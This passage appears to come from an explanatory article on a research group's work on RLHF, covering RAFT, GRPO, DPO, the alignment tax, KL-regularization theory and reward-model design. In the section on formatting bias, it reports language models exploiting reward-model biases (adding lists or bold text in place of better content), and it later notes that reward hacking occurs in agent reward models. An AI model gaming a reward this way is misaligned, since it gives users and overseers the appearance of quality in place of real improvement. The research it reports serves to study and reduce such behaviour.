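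They trained two models on about 860,000 problems, with four answers per problem. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or −1, so there was no reward model to exploit. They also built an improved version, RAFT++. The model changes during each round, but its training answers come from the version at the start of the round. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token according to how much more likely the current model is to write it than the earlier version was, with a cap on the weight. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, over 16 attempts at each problem.

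| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, even though it did not learn from wrong answers. Plain RAFT was slightly behind PPO, so its 2023 lead over PPO did not carry over to this task. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds and then slowed down. By then its answers had become much less varied, which left it with few new approaches to try. Learning from wrong answers seems to help mainly by keeping the model from settling too early on one way of solving a problem.

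Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's features one at a time to Reinforce, the older and simpler algorithm behind it, to find out what gave GRPO its advantage. Suppose all four answers to a problem are wrong and each gets a reward of −1. GRPO subtracts the average, also −1, which leaves zero, so the problem has no effect on training. Reinforce pushes the model away from all four answers without indicating what would have been right. Dropping these problems gave Reinforce its biggest improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. The group concluded that GRPO works well mostly because it skips such problems. Reinforce-Rej, which drops problems whose answers are all wrong or all right, did as well as GRPO.

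One of their own results fits this explanation badly. Subtracting the average, without the division, also cancels the all-wrong problems, yet that version earned no more reward than plain Reinforce. The small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO gives better support to the broader conclusion that the choice of training examples matters more than the details of the algorithm. That conclusion applies to tasks where a program can check the answer, which is rarely possible with human preferences.

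### The alignment tax

Training a model to please people can make it worse at other things, whatever the algorithm. Lin, Lin and colleagues measured this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained it on HH-RLHF with a version of RAFT and tested it during training on French-to-English translation, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

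They then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only low-rank adapters, and mixing in some of the original training text. All of them involved a trade-off, because whatever preserved the old abilities also reduced the reward. The best compromise was usually the simplest method, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

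averaged weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after

For example, if a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.70 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.60. This averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try several values of α on the finished models. Mixing in original text did better than averaging only on reading comprehension, even when there was four times as much original text as RLHF data. That was still about 0.03% of the text the model had first learned from, too little to cover everything the model could do.

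Lin and colleagues think averaging the two models works because they rely on partly different features of the text, and a combination of features is less likely to fail than either set alone. Averaging should help most where the tasks have a lot in common. The early layers of a language model handle basics such as word meanings, which are useful for both translation and conversation. When the group averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved.

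They therefore divided the layers into three blocks and gave each its own α, choosing the combination that gave the highest reward for a given average. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and without scores from before the DPO training it is impossible to tell how much of the loss they recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remains, and they recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces it without harming alignment. Under their formula, four fifths of the result would come from the old model, so the claim is surprisingly strong, unless they measured α the other way round in the experiments.

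### What Zhang means by alignment

In these papers, fitting a model to human preferences usually means raising its score from a reward model. The harms they mention are those of existing products, not of AI systems that escape human control, which is a central worry for many other alignment researchers. Dong and colleagues were concerned about misuse, unfair results and bias that models pick up from their training data. Lin and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and considered physical, psychological and social harm. Diao and colleagues asked people not to use LMFlow for unethical purposes and advised them to check models and datasets for bias before using them.

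Zhang's views on catastrophic risk and AI regulation are unknown. No interview, talk or open letter in which he discusses either has turned up in English or Chinese. When he praised fast progress in the 2017 Synced interview, he was talking about theory, not safety.

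## What has his group found about learning from human preferences?

The group's most consistent finding is that a model learns more from comparisons between its own current responses than from a fixed dataset collected beforehand. However, the group later found that such training also makes the model quicker to exploit flaws in the reward model.

The group began with theory. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked which comparisons an LLM needs and how many. They posted the paper in December 2023 as *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*, and later retitled it and published it at ICML 2024.

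### From comparisons to a policy

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade each one, so RLHF starts from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these into scores. It assumes that every response a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

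P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)

If two responses have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A reward that is higher by 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and one that is higher by 2 raises it to 88%. To train a reward model, engineers look for the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable.

For a policy π and a starting model π₀, the objective of the last step of RLHF is

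J(π) = average of r(x, a) − η · KL(π‖π₀)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/η)

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with starting probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. The second response's probability rises to about 0.45 with η = 0.5, and to over 0.999 with η = 0.1.

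These papers refer to Zhang's earlier work. Xiong and colleagues contrast their problem with the contextual bandit of Langford and Zhang, in which the best rule picks a single action for each context. With the KL penalty, the best policy instead keeps some probability on every response the starting model might give, which suits a model meant to write varied text. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Zhang's 2023 textbook for the solution to this KL-penalized problem.

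No one can apply the formula directly to an LLM, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. PPO only approximates the solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, a) = η · ln(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the example with η = 0.5, the second response went from 0.1 to 0.45 and the first from 0.9 to 0.55. The difference in reward is therefore 0.5 · [ln(0.45/0.1) − ln(0.55/0.9)], which is 1, as it should be. Any policy implies a Bradley–Terry prediction for every pair of responses, and DPO adjusts the LLM until these predictions fit people's choices. It needs no separate reward model, and the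 LLM doesn't have to write anything during training.

### Why a fixed dataset falls short

DPO in this form is an offline method, meaning that it learns from comparisons that already exist. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. The estimated rewards are reliable only for responses like those in the data, but training moves the model towards other responses. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early work on Claude, where the KL divergence from the starting model went above 25. At that distance, a typical response from the trained model is about e^25, or 70 billion, times more probable under that model than under the starting one, so a dataset written by the starting model would almost never contain it.

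One remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward where there is little data. In practice, engineers can train several reward models and lower the score of a response when the models' scores for it differ. This keeps the policy away from responses nobody has judged, but it doesn't determine whether any of them are good.

The other remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, and Xiong and colleagues use two policies for this. The "main agent" is the best policy under the current reward estimate, and the "enhancer" differs from it where the reward is most uncertain. In each round, both respond to a batch of prompts, people compare the two responses, and the results go into the next reward estimate. Nobody will use the enhancer as a product, so its responses only have to make the comparisons informative. It must still stay fairly close to the main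 agent, because comparisons with absurd responses would be a waste. The allowed distance depends on how much information the enhancer is likely to gain.

If the reward is a linear function of d features, this procedure comes within ε of the best possible value of the objective after roughly d²/ε² comparisons, no matter how poor the original dataset is. But the proof requires a measure of uncertainty that no one knows how to compute exactly for a neural network. Practical versions use substitutes, such as sampling at different temperatures (degrees of randomness) or taking the best of several responses.

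The group tested the idea on a model with 3 billion parameters, using prompts from HH-RLHF. They used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, instead of people to choose the preferred response in every comparison and to compute the final "gold" reward. Offline DPO used about 77,000 comparisons. The iterative method started with 25,000 and added 52,000 over three rounds.

| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Average length |
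|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 | not given |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The iterative model also beat offline DPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4, with 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties. But this experiment didn't test the enhancer, because the second response in each pair came from the starting model. The theory allows this shortcut when the original data have good coverage.

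The results for RSO, or rejection sampling optimization, suggest that the iterative method's gain over offline DPO came more from new responses than from new feedback. RSO trains a reward model on the existing comparisons, uses it to label new responses, and runs DPO on those. It tries to sample from the ideal policy by rejecting most of what the starting model writes. If the best response's reward is 1 above the average and η = 0.1, it keeps only about one response in 22,000. The group's multi-step version goes through a series of intermediate policies, so it can keep more than a third of the responses at each step. This version made up most of the difference between offline DPO and the iterative method without any new labels from the gold model.

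The average length of the iterative model's responses also grew, from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the rise in reward, since many reward models favour long answers. Length probably explains little of the model's lead over offline DPO, because multi-step RSO did almost as well and its responses were no longer than offline DPO's.

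### RLHF Workflow

Anthropic and Meta had already reported good results from repeated rounds of feedback, but they had used PPO and had not released all their data and training details. In May 2024 Zhang's group and researchers at Salesforce published a version that others could reproduce. Since they couldn't afford human labellers, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on public preference datasets and used its scores instead. The recipe starts with SFT on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and then runs three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts:

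1. The current model writes 8 or 16 responses to each prompt (Dong and colleagues give both figures), half at a higher temperature than the rest.
2. The reward model scores them. The best and the worst form a pair, and the others are discarded.
3. DPO trains the model on all the pairs so far, with the SFT model as π₀ and η = 0.1.

Pairing the best response with the worst is a rough substitute for the enhancer, because it makes the two as different as possible while still drawing both from the current model.

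The team released its models, datasets and code, along with a step-by-step guide. The main test was AlpacaEval-2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for the length of its answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts. GSM-8K contains school mathematics problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

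| Model | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | GSM-8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 62.3 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 60.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 60.8 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 | 60.8 |
| Meta's LLaMA-3-8B chat model | 22.9 | 20.6 | 79.6 | 61.1 |

Iterative DPO clearly beat offline DPO on both conversation tests, with little sign of an alignment tax. The choice of reward model mattered as much. When the team labeled the data with UltraRM-13B instead of its own reward model, the AlpacaEval-2 score fell below that of offline DPO. A length penalty shortened responses by about 40%, which raised one conversation score and lowered the other, so at least one of these tests must be sensitive to length.

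Dong and colleagues warned against reading too much into such scores. They could have reported 44.84 on AlpacaEval-2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but the model with those scores did much worse on academic benchmarks. They chose which model to release partly by having people judge answers to randomly selected prompts.

LLaMA-3-8B and the GPT-4 models in the comparison are now long out of date. By 2025 the group had moved on to newer open models, such as Qwen2.5 and the models DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, and its tests had shifted towards mathematics problems with checkable answers and towards benchmarks for reward models.

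### How the KL penalty saves data

The 2023 theory implied that halving the remaining error takes four times as many comparisons, as in an ordinary bandit problem without a KL penalty. But in practice, RLHF gets good results from tens of thousands of examples, far fewer than most deep reinforcement learning needs. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) showed that the penalty itself can explain at least some of the difference.

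Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. A small error in the estimated rewards can then make it choose the wrong response, with a loss proportional to the error. With the penalty, the policy changes gradually as the rewards change, and because the objective is flat near its peak, a small error reduces its value very little. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loss is at most the average squared error divided by η. The squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, while the error itself shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

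Once ε is small enough, the learner therefore needs on the order of 1/(η·ε) samples, instead of 1/ε², to come within ε of the best objective. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constants and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

Their algorithm has two stages. It first collects feedback on responses from the starting model and trains an intermediate policy, then collects the rest of the feedback on that policy's responses. This is convenient in practice because a company could gather its human feedback in two large batches. Poor coverage by the starting model lengthens the first stage, but it no longer multiplies the feedback needed in the second, as it did in earlier analyses. With comparisons instead of numerical ratings, however, the bound on the feedback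 needed includes a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the rewards. When B = 10, that factor is about 22,000.

The algorithm still needs a starting model with reasonable coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement by using optimism, the reverse of the pessimism used for fixed datasets. Their learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has little data on, which leads it to try them. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best penalized policy, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds T instead of its square root. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, √T grows tenfold, while ln T grows by half. The proof covers numerical rewards, such as a score for whether an answer is correct. The researchers expect that known techniques can extend it to comparisons between responses.

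Both papers assume that the learner can compute the ideal policy for any estimated reward, which real training only approximates. They also measure success by the penalized objective. A developer who lowers η to get more reward loses some of the saving, because both bounds grow as η shrinks. The group has continued this work. *Publications* lists an ICLR 2026 paper that, judging by its title, studies fixed datasets and a wider family of penalties than KL divergence.

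### The reward model as a stand-in for people

In both the 3-billion-parameter test and RLHF Workflow, the new feedback came from a reward model instead of people. One objection is that this trains an LLM to score well with a reward model that may have learned people's preferences badly.

One reason the group gives for using a learned reward model in place of human feedback is that human feedback costs more than most open projects can afford. Dong and colleagues also suspect that a reward model handles unfamiliar cases better than the LLM does, because judging a response is easier than writing one. Human labels are also imperfect, and Xiong and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 70% between people. Even so, they prefer human feedback to a learned reward, because human judgement stays reliable when the model's responses become very different from the training data.

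The group's own results considerably strengthen the objection. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how much formatting affects a judge's choices. They took responses with a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and had various models choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of cases, and a reward model trained on the RLHF Workflow preference data chose it in 95.5%. People also tend to prefer bold text and lists, but usually less strongly than GPT-4. GPT-4 also prefers emojis and links, but people don't. These biases weaken the AlpacaEval-2 results too, since GPT-4 is the judge and the adjustment corrects only for length.

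Very little data can create such a bias. A reward model trained on data without lists preferred them 51% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. LLMs then exploited the bias, because adding a list is easier than improving the content. Iterative DPO and PPO amplified it more than offline DPO did. After one round on 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO was about as biased as offline DPO after 60,000. Iterative DPO is therefore more efficient than offline DPO at exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, as well as at finding better responses.

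Deleting every pair with formatted responses removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. They trained it so that the sum of the scores predicts people's choices, while the quality score is as unrelated as possible to the number of bold words or list items. Developers then use only the quality score. This method cut the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, but it works only for biases that someone has already noticed and can count.

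A reward model can also fail because people want different things. Suppose half of all users prefer the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half only 10% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model will predict the average, 50%, which is wrong for every user. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that when groups differ in this way, a single model has an error that no amount of data can remove.

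MiCRo, which won the group its EMNLP award, trains several reward functions and a router that sets how much weight each gets for a given prompt. It learns them from ordinary comparisons, without data on which group a person belongs to. A second stage adjusts the router to a user's instructions or background using a few examples. Suppose two reward functions start with equal weight, and one gave the user's actual choice a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1. At the standard setting, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Shen and colleagues report that MiCRo performs about as well as methods that need expensive, detailed labels for qualities such as helpfulness.

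A third weakness is that most reward models produce a number without giving reasons. To address this, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained an LLM to reason in writing before it chooses between two responses. For conversation, it first lists weighted criteria that suit the question. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. The team first trained it on about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for choosing the response that the dataset marks as better and −1 for choosing the other.

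The best version of RM-R1, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three reward-model benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best earlier model, which has 70 billion. The gain came mostly from RM-Bench, the benchmark that requires the most reasoning, where RM-R1 scored 83.9% and the older model 70.9%. The older model did better on RewardBench, 95.1% to 90.9%. RM-R1 also takes a lot of computation to run, because it writes out its reasoning for every pair of responses it compares. Finding the best of eight responses takes at least seven of these comparisons, while an ordinary reward model needs eight quick scores. Zhang is the tenth of twelve authors, so he probably contributed less to this paper than to the theoretical ones.

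Written reasons make it easier for people to spot a bad judgement, but RM-R1 still learns from existing preference labels and can pick up their biases. The group's newer work extends reward models to harder material. OpenGenAlign (2026) is a preference dataset and benchmark for long, open-ended texts. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) applies RM-R1's approach to AI agents, which act over many steps. The paper argues that existing reward models for agents give only a number for each step, which encourages reward hacking and doesn't tell the agent how to correct a mistake.
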